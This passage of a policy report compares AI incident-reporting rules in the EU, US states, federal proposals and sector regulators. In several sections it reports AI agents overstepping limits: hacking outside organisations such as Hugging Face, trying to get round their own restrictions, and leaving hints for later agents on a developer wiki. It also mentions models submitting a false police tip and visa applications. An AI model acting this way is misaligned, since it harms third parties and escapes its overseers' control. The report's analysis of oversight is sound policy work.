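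The code doesn't require signatories to report near misses separately. Data on near misses belongs in an incident report only when it seems connected to the incident. However, a signatory must also revise its Model Report, which explains to the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, if a near miss materially undermines that explanation. It must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of its approval. For a developer's most capable models, the code normally requires an update at least every six months anyway. The AI Office can therefore learn of a near miss through an updated Model Report, but the company decides whether the event was important enough.

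### Who signed, and what changes for those who did not

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported that the company objected to other parts of the code. xAI must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules, but for incident reporting it is in the same position as a full signatory.

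Meta refused to sign any part of the code. The company said the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). The leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, aren't on the list of signatories either.

The Act still binds these companies if they offer their models in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a company that has not signed the code should report to the AI Office on how it intends to comply. It sends this report, and any incident reports, through EU SEND, the secure platform signatories also use. A standard template for incident reports has been available since 4 November 2025. The template covers the information in Commitment 9, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* notes,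 so a non-signatory that uses it will provide much the same facts as a signatory.

The main difference is that Meta has not accepted the 2, 5, 10 and 15-day reporting limits. If Meta took a month to report a death, the Commission would probably cite the code as evidence of what counts as prompt, and Meta would struggle to defend itself. But they would have to argue about what "undue delay" means, whereas a signatory would have missed a specific deadline.

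### What the AI Office can now do

For the first year after the duties took effect, the Commission could not enforce them and needed developers' consent even to examine a model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May 2026, while Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

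On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained formal powers to demand information, require access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine a company, or require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with the formal powers for when dialogue is not enough.

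The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. It sent two sets of formal information requests, which Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes in some detail. One set asked about model safety and security, outside evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. (Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August.)

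A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers to such a request risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. California's maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expects more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine. That seems plausible, since a company keeps losing money and customers while its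 product is off the market.

### How the Commission handled OpenAI's notices

The AI Office still had no power to compel anything when OpenAI first briefed the Commission on the Hugging Face intrusion in July. Commission officials said on 31 July that they expected more information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The reported investigation came two and a half months later.

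The investigators' task is harder because the models were still in testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at that stage. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. The Commission's decision on whether such models are covered could matter more than any fine, because developers often use their most capable models internally first.

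Between 11 May and 2 July 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some tried to get round their own restrictions or exploit security flaws in the site. Four researchers traced 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but declined to say when it had arrived.

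That same month the Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. It adds that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before the duty to report applies.

The Commission seems to have had a working relationship with OpenAI throughout, which probably gets it information faster than a formal demand would. But outsiders cannot check whether the company reported on time. In the DseWiki case, nobody outside OpenAI and the Commission knows the date of the report, and in the RubyGems case, the Commission has not said publicly whether OpenAI owed one. The Commission could publish the date of each report and its view on whether the duty applied without revealing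 anything useful to a hacker or a competitor. Other developers would then have a much better idea of what they must report.

### What one office and a large market make possible

The EU has no leading frontier developer of its own, so its rules have to work mainly on companies based elsewhere. The AI Office has more influence over American companies than any single member state would, because giving up customers in all 27 EU countries would be expensive. Meta rejected the code but remained subject to the Act.

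If all reports on frontier models go to one recipient, a developer also files only once, and the same officials can compare incidents across companies. They are therefore better placed than separate regulators to recognise when errors in different industries come from a fault in one model.

National authorities will have a harder time with high-risk systems. In the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), officials warned that enforcement also depends on member states appointing national authorities and giving them enough resources. Some governments were slow to act. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*, a Polish parliamentary committee had only just adopted a draft law to set up an oversight body in June 2026.

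The AI Office must also read incident reports, evaluate new models and check the paperwork of dozens of companies, and it could face several complex failures at once. Fortune reported in July 2026 that the EU was expanding the office. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and the national authorities.

### What the European system lacks

The biggest gap is the lack of independent investigation. After an air crash, investigators who work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer examine the wreckage. Under both European tracks, the company whose product failed investigates the failure and reports its cause. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model, but those powers are for checking whether the company complied with the law. They are not for finding out why an accident happened, which compliance checks may not reveal because a company may follow every rule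 and still have a serious accident.

The rules on evidence are also uneven. After an incident, Article 73 forbids a company to change a high-risk system in ways that might hide the cause before it tells the authorities. Commitment 9 has no equivalent for frontier models, though it requires companies to keep the relevant information they gather. A developer could keep its notes but retrain the model, leaving the AI Office to evaluate a model that no longer behaves as it did during the incident. Extending the Article 73 rule to frontier models would be a simple improvement, provided that a company could still switch off a dangerous model at once and save a copy.

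Neither Article 73 nor Commitment 9 requires anyone to share the lessons of an incident with other developers. The AI Office receives reports through a confidential platform and can keep them to itself, whereas an alert centre on the Danube that learns of a spill must warn the countries downstream. Confidentiality makes sense for unpatched security flaws, but if an agent escapes from one company's test environment through a common configuration error, its competitors need to hear about the error quickly.

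People harmed by a model have few formal ways to complain about its developer. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers. Companies that build products on a model can use a separate channel, and people with a professional connection to the developer can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. If a rogue agent damages a website, the website's owner may well not belong to either group. The owner could still write to the Commission or the developer, but would have no dedicated procedure.

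### Delay, simplification and the reply

ActuIA's *New Milestone for the AI Act* reports that a group of companies asked for a moratorium, under the slogan "Stop the Clock", before the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies have also complained about unclear definitions and overlapping laws. They had a good case on high-risk systems, because the Commission was late with its guidance.

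The Act required guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission didn't publish a draft until that September, and it invited comments until November. *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (European Commission, 2025) describes the reporting duty as an early warning system that should also make companies accountable, and leaves reports under Article 55 to separate rules. In December the Commission said it would develop the guidance in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In May 2026, nine months after the deadline, the Commission's website still showed only the draft, and no final version seems to have followed.

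Lawmakers granted much of the delay that industry wanted. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends and simplifies the Act, postponed the rules on high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission. Article 73 was due to start in August 2026, but it binds practically no one until the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

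A wider Omnibus package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 also included a single entry point for incident reports under several cybersecurity and data-protection laws, but not for reports under the AI Act. A company whose AI agent exposes personal data may therefore still have to report the same event to several authorities, the kind of duplication that businesses most reasonably object to.

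Critics of the companies reply that industry has already had plenty of influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that large technology companies had privileged access to the drafting of the code and used it to weaken the text. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* reports their claim that US companies made up nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model developers, while 350 organisations from civil society, universities and European business had less opportunity to take part. Google complained that other participants heavily outweighed developers. It made sense to consult developers closely on rules about their own models, but the workshops should have been more transparent.

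The case for delay is much weaker for frontier models than for high-risk systems. Developers had the code from July 2025 and the reporting template from that November, well before anyone could fine them, and most of the leading Western companies had signed the code. For high-risk systems, postponing expensive design requirements that companies could not yet interpret was fair, but postponing the reporting duty as well was less sensible. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, and a company doesn't need finished technical standards to tell an authority that its product has seriously injured someone. Lawmakers could have started with the reporting duty and used the first year of reports to improve the guidance.

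## What have US states and the federal government made binding?

Three US states have passed safety laws for frontier AI developers, but only California's was in force in December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Federal agencies have issued guidance and members of Congress have drafted several bills, but no federal law yet requires developers to test frontier models or report incidents.

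### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required a kill switch for models and a fixed testing regime, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. It would also have given developers 72 hours to report an incident and made them strictly liable, so victims would not have had to prove carelessness.

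Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting (AI Safety Newsletter, *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*). The legislature then passed SB 53, which the newsletter calls a weaker sequel. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out its main duties.

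SB 53 mostly regulates what developers disclose and whether they keep their commitments, not how they build or test their models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later rules. That was a sensible start in 2025, but it only works if the law defines incidents broadly enough to capture that evidence.

### How SB 53 enforces a company's own promises

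The law covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It makes one of the Seoul promises binding by requiring these developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and update it every year. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

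Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can ask a court to fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If the company releases a model without that test, it violates SB 53, even though the law does not itself require the test. If it then announces that the experts approved the model, it commits a second violation. A competitor that never promised outside testing can legally release a model without it.

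The fines are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A false statement to the public could still cost a company much more in lost customers and private lawsuits.

### What happens to a report in California

Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. The text on Counsel Stack gives them 15 days from discovery. The initial form requires only four things:

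- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it involved internal use of the model.

Developers can send the 24-hour notice of an imminent danger to the police or a public safety agency, so the emergency office may not be the first to hear of the most urgent cases. Smaller frontier developers must also report, and members of the public may.

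The office must review every developer's report, but the reporting section does not require it to investigate the cause or order a fix. After considering the risks to trade secrets and security, the office or the attorney general may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but other developers are not listed as recipients.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. The first summary may contain very little, since California decided that even the Hugging Face intrusion did not qualify. If it describes a single incident, readers may be able to guess the company, because so few companies train models of this size.

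Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models, although the developer writes both the assessment and the summary.

Whistleblower protection provides a partial check on developers' decisions about what to report. Developers may not retaliate against employees responsible for managing these risks who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. If managers decide that an event is not reportable, an engineer who disagrees can therefore raise it elsewhere. But the protection depends on the same concept of catastrophic risk as much of the reporting duty does, so this law may not protect an employee worried about a lesser failure.

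### What New York and Illinois added

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the law close to California's.

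Like California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act gives large developers more duties than small ones, including a duty to publish and follow a framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation.

One important difference between New York's rules and California's is the deadline for reporting incidents. New York's is 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the same as in the vetoed SB 1047. A company that must report an incident to both states will have to do most of the work within three days, so California's longer deadline will matter less from January.

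The second difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, can write and enforce detailed rules. It could use this authority to clarify what a report must contain without waiting for the legislature. It will probably have less freedom to widen the statutory definition of an incident, which is where the California law failed in July.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to require annual outside audits of frontier developers. The audits begin in January 2028. Auditors must have proven expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They assess the company's internal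 controls and whether it has substantially complied with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version and send both to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

An auditor can find that a company has ignored its framework, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The audit still improves on California's system, in which nobody outside the company routinely checks compliance. Illinois also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

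### Can three states set a national standard?

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect created a national compliance standard. Lawmakers estimate that these states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026). A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so it would gain little from writing a separate safety framework for Illinois customers. People in Texas can also read the published framework, but their state can't enforce it.

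OpenAI favours compatible state laws as a route to a national standard, and it endorsed the Illinois bill. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that it was the first major AI developer to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also called for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

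OpenAI proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have met this test. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the visa applications would not have, because the models used forms open to anyone. An agent that broke into only its developer's own systems would not meet it either. The proposal would therefore close the gap that had just embarrassed OpenAI and California, but it would leave out several other failures from the same year.

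Even so, the word "could" is valuable because it would cover an agent that got past a third party's security, without anyone having to prove injury or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI made the request ten days before the legislature's session ended on 31 August, and no amendment seems to have followed.

### What federal agencies ask for

US agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in official communications and non-statutory documents because of an executive order, according to ExecutiveGov. Elsewhere "super intelligence" usually means AI that exceeds human intelligence, but a federal notice about an "SI incident" may concern an ordinary model. Existing statutes still use "artificial intelligence".

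The most detailed federal document on incidents is a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued in October 2026. The agencies grouped the practices into five phases, and the examples below show steps from each phase.

1. Preparing. A developer decides in advance who can stop an agent and how.
2. Detecting. Staff watch for unexpected activity.
3. Responding. They shut down the unwanted behaviour.
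4. Recovering. They confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work.
5. Reporting. They notify the government.

The practices adapt NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents, so a company with a competent security team will recognise most of the procedure, which should make them cheap to adopt. For the same reason, Congress or a state could turn them into law without inventing a new process, much as the power industry's voluntary standards became binding after the 2003 blackout.

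The White House's Super Intelligence Force takes a firmer tone. In October it demanded that companies notify those affected by incidents, but the legal basis for this demand is hard to identify. Breach-notification laws can apply when an agent exposes personal data, and contracts may require a company to warn its customers, but federal law does not generally require AI developers to disclose what their agents do. The Institute for Law & AI considers the government's existing powers over models legally questionable and wants Congress to fix this soon.

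The task force's 31 December deadline for hiring outside auditors has a similar weakness, because it rests on September's voluntary accord. Companies will probably comply, because few want a public quarrel with the White House, but a company that missed the deadline would not be breaking the law.

### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three comprehensive bills. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues and shows the FRONTIER Act in the revised form that Representative Lori Trahan proposed in November 2026.

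| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy |
| Regulator | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department | A new one in the Commerce Department |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators based inside the companies |
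| Power to block a model | Yes, if it is dangerous | Every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detailed picture of how a federal system might work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), a large developer would be one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years. That test would include a well-funded start-up that California would treat as small. Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit.

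Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation. It would judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would go beyond checking whether a company had kept its promises. But the standard is very loose, and the company would choose and presumably pay the organisation applying it.

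If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could restrict the model's release, development or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The government would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. These time limits seem a fair compromise because the government could act before it had complete proof but could not keep a model off the market indefinitely on an old suspicion.

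The summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident, without California's requirement that someone die or be injured. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. It would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, or in September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027.

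Two narrower proposals focus on incidents and shutdowns. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports to the Commerce Department within seven days and notice to Congress within 48 hours. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require reports to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

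Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, but the bill probably would not have covered that event. It excludes incidents during structured testing, where the intrusion began, and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The sponsors could fix this by limiting the exclusion to tests that affect nobody outside the company.

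### One national rule or many state rules

Pre-emption is when federal law overrides state law. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that the stated aim was to avoid "50 discordant" state standards. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Lieu's office replied that only Congress could create a framework with that effect. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

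The White House has also lobbied against state bills directly. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican-written frontier safety bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Like California's law, the bill set a 15-day reporting deadline and required companies to publish safety plans, but it also added protections for children using chatbots. It had passed a House committee without dissent but later died in the state Senate.

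Only three states have frontier safety laws, and Illinois and New York largely copied California's. A company can satisfy most of the duties the laws share by meeting the strictest version of each. Supporters of a single national rule reasonably argue that a developer shouldn't need a separate legal team for every state where it has customers, but these laws are a poor example of that problem. A national authority could, however, compare incidents from across the country.

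SB 53 also lets developers avoid duplicate incident reports. California's emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead, but if it opts in and fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a company that opted in. The October practices would qualify only if they were strict enough and aimed at catastrophic risk.

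The main objection to pre-emption is that it may remove state rules without replacing them. If the executive order had succeeded immediately, SB 53 would have disappeared and no federal reporting duty would have replaced it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a federal framework in exchange for a three-year block on state laws about AI development. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the block to get state measures struck down in court.

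In July the first version of the FRONTIER Act dropped the three-year limit but covered a narrower set of subjects. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September likewise combined a power to block unsafe models with an override of state laws.

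These proposals would have replaced the state laws with federal duties that were stronger in several respects. Their weakness was that they would have prevented states from tightening the rules later. California's definition of an incident proved too narrow within seven months of taking effect. If Congress makes a similar mistake in a law that also prevents states from acting, the mistake will remain until Congress corrects it.

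By November the argument had moved towards a federal minimum. Under Trahan's revised summary, federal law would pre-empt only weaker state laws, and Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A minimum would still cause some disputes. If a state required reports within 72 hours but covered fewer events than the federal law, a court might have to decide which law was stronger. Congress could avoid most such cases by having courts compare individual duties instead of whole statutes.

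Obernolte has not signed on to Trahan's changes. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 of the 100 senators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will be four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Trump has resisted measures that could hinder the industry (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026), so a strong bill would need either his support or many Republican votes.

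Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and the Utah bill's author has won a seat in the chamber where the bill failed.

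## Should reports go to sector regulators or to one AI authority?

A report should go first to the regulator of the industry where the harm happened, because that regulator can usually order a fix. But someone also has to compare reports across industries, and most existing forms have no place to record whether an AI model was involved, or which one.

Four industries already have compulsory reporting or have a law that provides for it.

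| Regime | What triggers a report | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US road vehicles | A crash on a public road with an automated system in use within the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for serious crashes, the middle of the next month for lesser ones | The road-safety regulator, NHTSA |
| US medical devices | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | 30 days for manufacturers, 5 working days in urgent cases | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
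| EU medical devices | A fault that caused, or might have caused, death or serious harm to health | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The national authority for devices |
| EU finance, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major computer-related incident | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major, and normally within 24 hours of discovery | The firm's financial regulator |
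| US critical infrastructure, under a 2022 law | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, once the final rule is in force | The cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| EU critical infrastructure, under the NIS2 directive | An incident that causes severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | The national cybersecurity team or regulator |

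### Road vehicles

Before 2021, carmakers already reported some deaths and injuries to NHTSA, but their reports did not identify vehicles with automated driving. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the reports also came only once a quarter, and only if somebody had alleged a defect. NHTSA therefore ordered named companies, now 106, to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving, or driver assistance, which steers and controls the speed while a person watches the road.

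In June 2025 NHTSA revised its order to give companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. The old deadline had forced them to keep staff on call at weekends, although NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. It also stopped asking for second reports of the same crash, monthly forms from companies with nothing to report, and reports of minor bumps in which another vehicle hit the automated one. NHTSA estimates that annual paperwork has fallen from 31,319 hours to 19,208, partly because companies now have more practice.

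NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, including updates (*Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2026). That looks high, because the estimate includes 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems, while Wiacek counted 1,493 in the four years to June 2025 (*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, 2026). But the numbers are rising quickly. Crashes of cars and other light vehicles rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, with another 434 in the first half of 2025.

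Nobody can tell from these counts whether the technology is becoming more dangerous, because companies don't have to report how far their vehicles drive. Many of the crashes may not have been the software's fault. In 97% of the rear-end crashes Wiacek reviewed, another vehicle ran into the automated one.

The records also need a lot of filtering. IIHS (2026), a road-safety institute funded by insurers, excluded 25% of the records it examined for a study of highly automated vehicles. The excluded events happened off the public road, had a person driving, or involved no crash. It judged 78% of the rest to be milder than the crashes people normally report to the police, which left about one in six of the original records for comparison with human drivers.

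Readers can usually tell that AI was involved, because the form asks which type of system was in use. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies have sometimes confused the two types, and that a manufacturer may never hear about a crash in a privately owned car. Tesla had also asked the regulator to withhold parts of its reports. Fuller versions released later suggested that remote human operators had been driving in at least two of its robotaxi crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Readers who saw only the redacted reports could easily have blamed the software for those crashes.

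Compulsory reporting gives a much fuller and faster record of incidents than press coverage. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, found only 75 self-driving incidents in more than ten years of a public database built from media reports. The average reporting delay was 170 days.

NHTSA says the crash reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. In May 2026 it also opened an investigation into the self-driving company Avride after identifying 16 crashes. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes without keeping a safe distance, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. NHTSA also uses complaints and news reports, so the reporting order may be only partly responsible for these actions.

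A crash-based trigger misses dangerous behaviour that does not end in a collision. Waymo's robotaxis drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing, but Waymo reported no collisions, so the order would not have required a report. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's software fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). NHTSA had reviewed the order in May 2026 and declined to add near misses because of the extra burden. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

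### Medical devices

The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, and the ones that involve AI are difficult to find. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists the main fields in these reports as the device and its manufacturer, the type of event, the dates, and written descriptions. None of these fields shows whether AI was involved, so researchers have to start from a list of AI products and look for matching reports.

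*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports on 823 devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023. Some fields were completely empty, and the information in others was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The reports contained nothing about the data used to train and check the software, such as whether it resembled the patients later treated. The study lists a mismatch between that data and those patients as one of the most significant risks of AI devices.

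*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers every AI device cleared up to July 2023. Of these devices, 5.2% had reported adverse events after going on sale, and manufacturers recalled 5.8%. Both rates are lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route.

AI devices may be safer, but their failures are also harder to notice. A radiographer knows at once when a scanner breaks down, but if software misses a tumour, the patient may go home reassured, and the doctor who finds the tumour a year later may not think of the software. More devices had recalls than had adverse-event reports, so at least some devices were recalled without an adverse-event report.

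The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, leaves the reporting of deaths and injuries caused by AI medical devices to the existing device rules. It requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights. Manufacturers therefore don't have to report the same injury twice, but an AI authority may not receive a report of a fatal misdiagnosis unless the device regulator passes it on.

### Finance

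DORA has applied since January 2025 and has the shortest deadline of the six regimes. A firm sends an update within 72 hours of its first notice and a final report within about a month. National regulators pass reports to the European supervisory authorities, which must publish anonymised totals every year. It is too early to say what the reports have changed.

The form asks for the cause in broad categories, such as system failure, human error and malicious action, but AI isn't one of them. It does ask whether the incident began with an outside supplier. Firms must also keep a register of their technology suppliers, so a regulator that suspects one supplier can look up which other firms use it, an advantage over the medical system. However, a bank may buy its AI assistant from a software company that rents the underlying model from someone else, and the report may name only the software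 company.

International banks face similar incident-reporting duties in many countries. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, therefore published a common format for incident reports, known as FIRE, in 2025. Each authority decides whether to use it and keeps its own triggers and deadlines. That makes the format easier to adopt than a shared law, and adding a few fields for AI would be a small change.

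Financial regulators generally keep incident reports confidential. Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, point out that AI trading failures are therefore largely missing from public AI incident databases. One example is the sharp fall in Japanese and American shares on 5 August 2024, which an IMF official suggested AI-driven trading may have influenced. They also note that no existing financial framework, including DORA, requires comprehensive disclosure of AI incidents.

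One proposed solution is a global database to which only regulators would contribute. It would cover AI-driven trades that moved a price by more than 5% or pushed trading volume more than 20% away from its 30-day average. The proposal was tested on 2,999 invented incidents, so the results show how an analyst might sort the data but not how often such failures happen. The database would leave out dates to protect trading secrets. That would seriously weaken comparisons between industries, because timing may be the first clue that a bank and a hospital have the same problem.

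### Critical infrastructure

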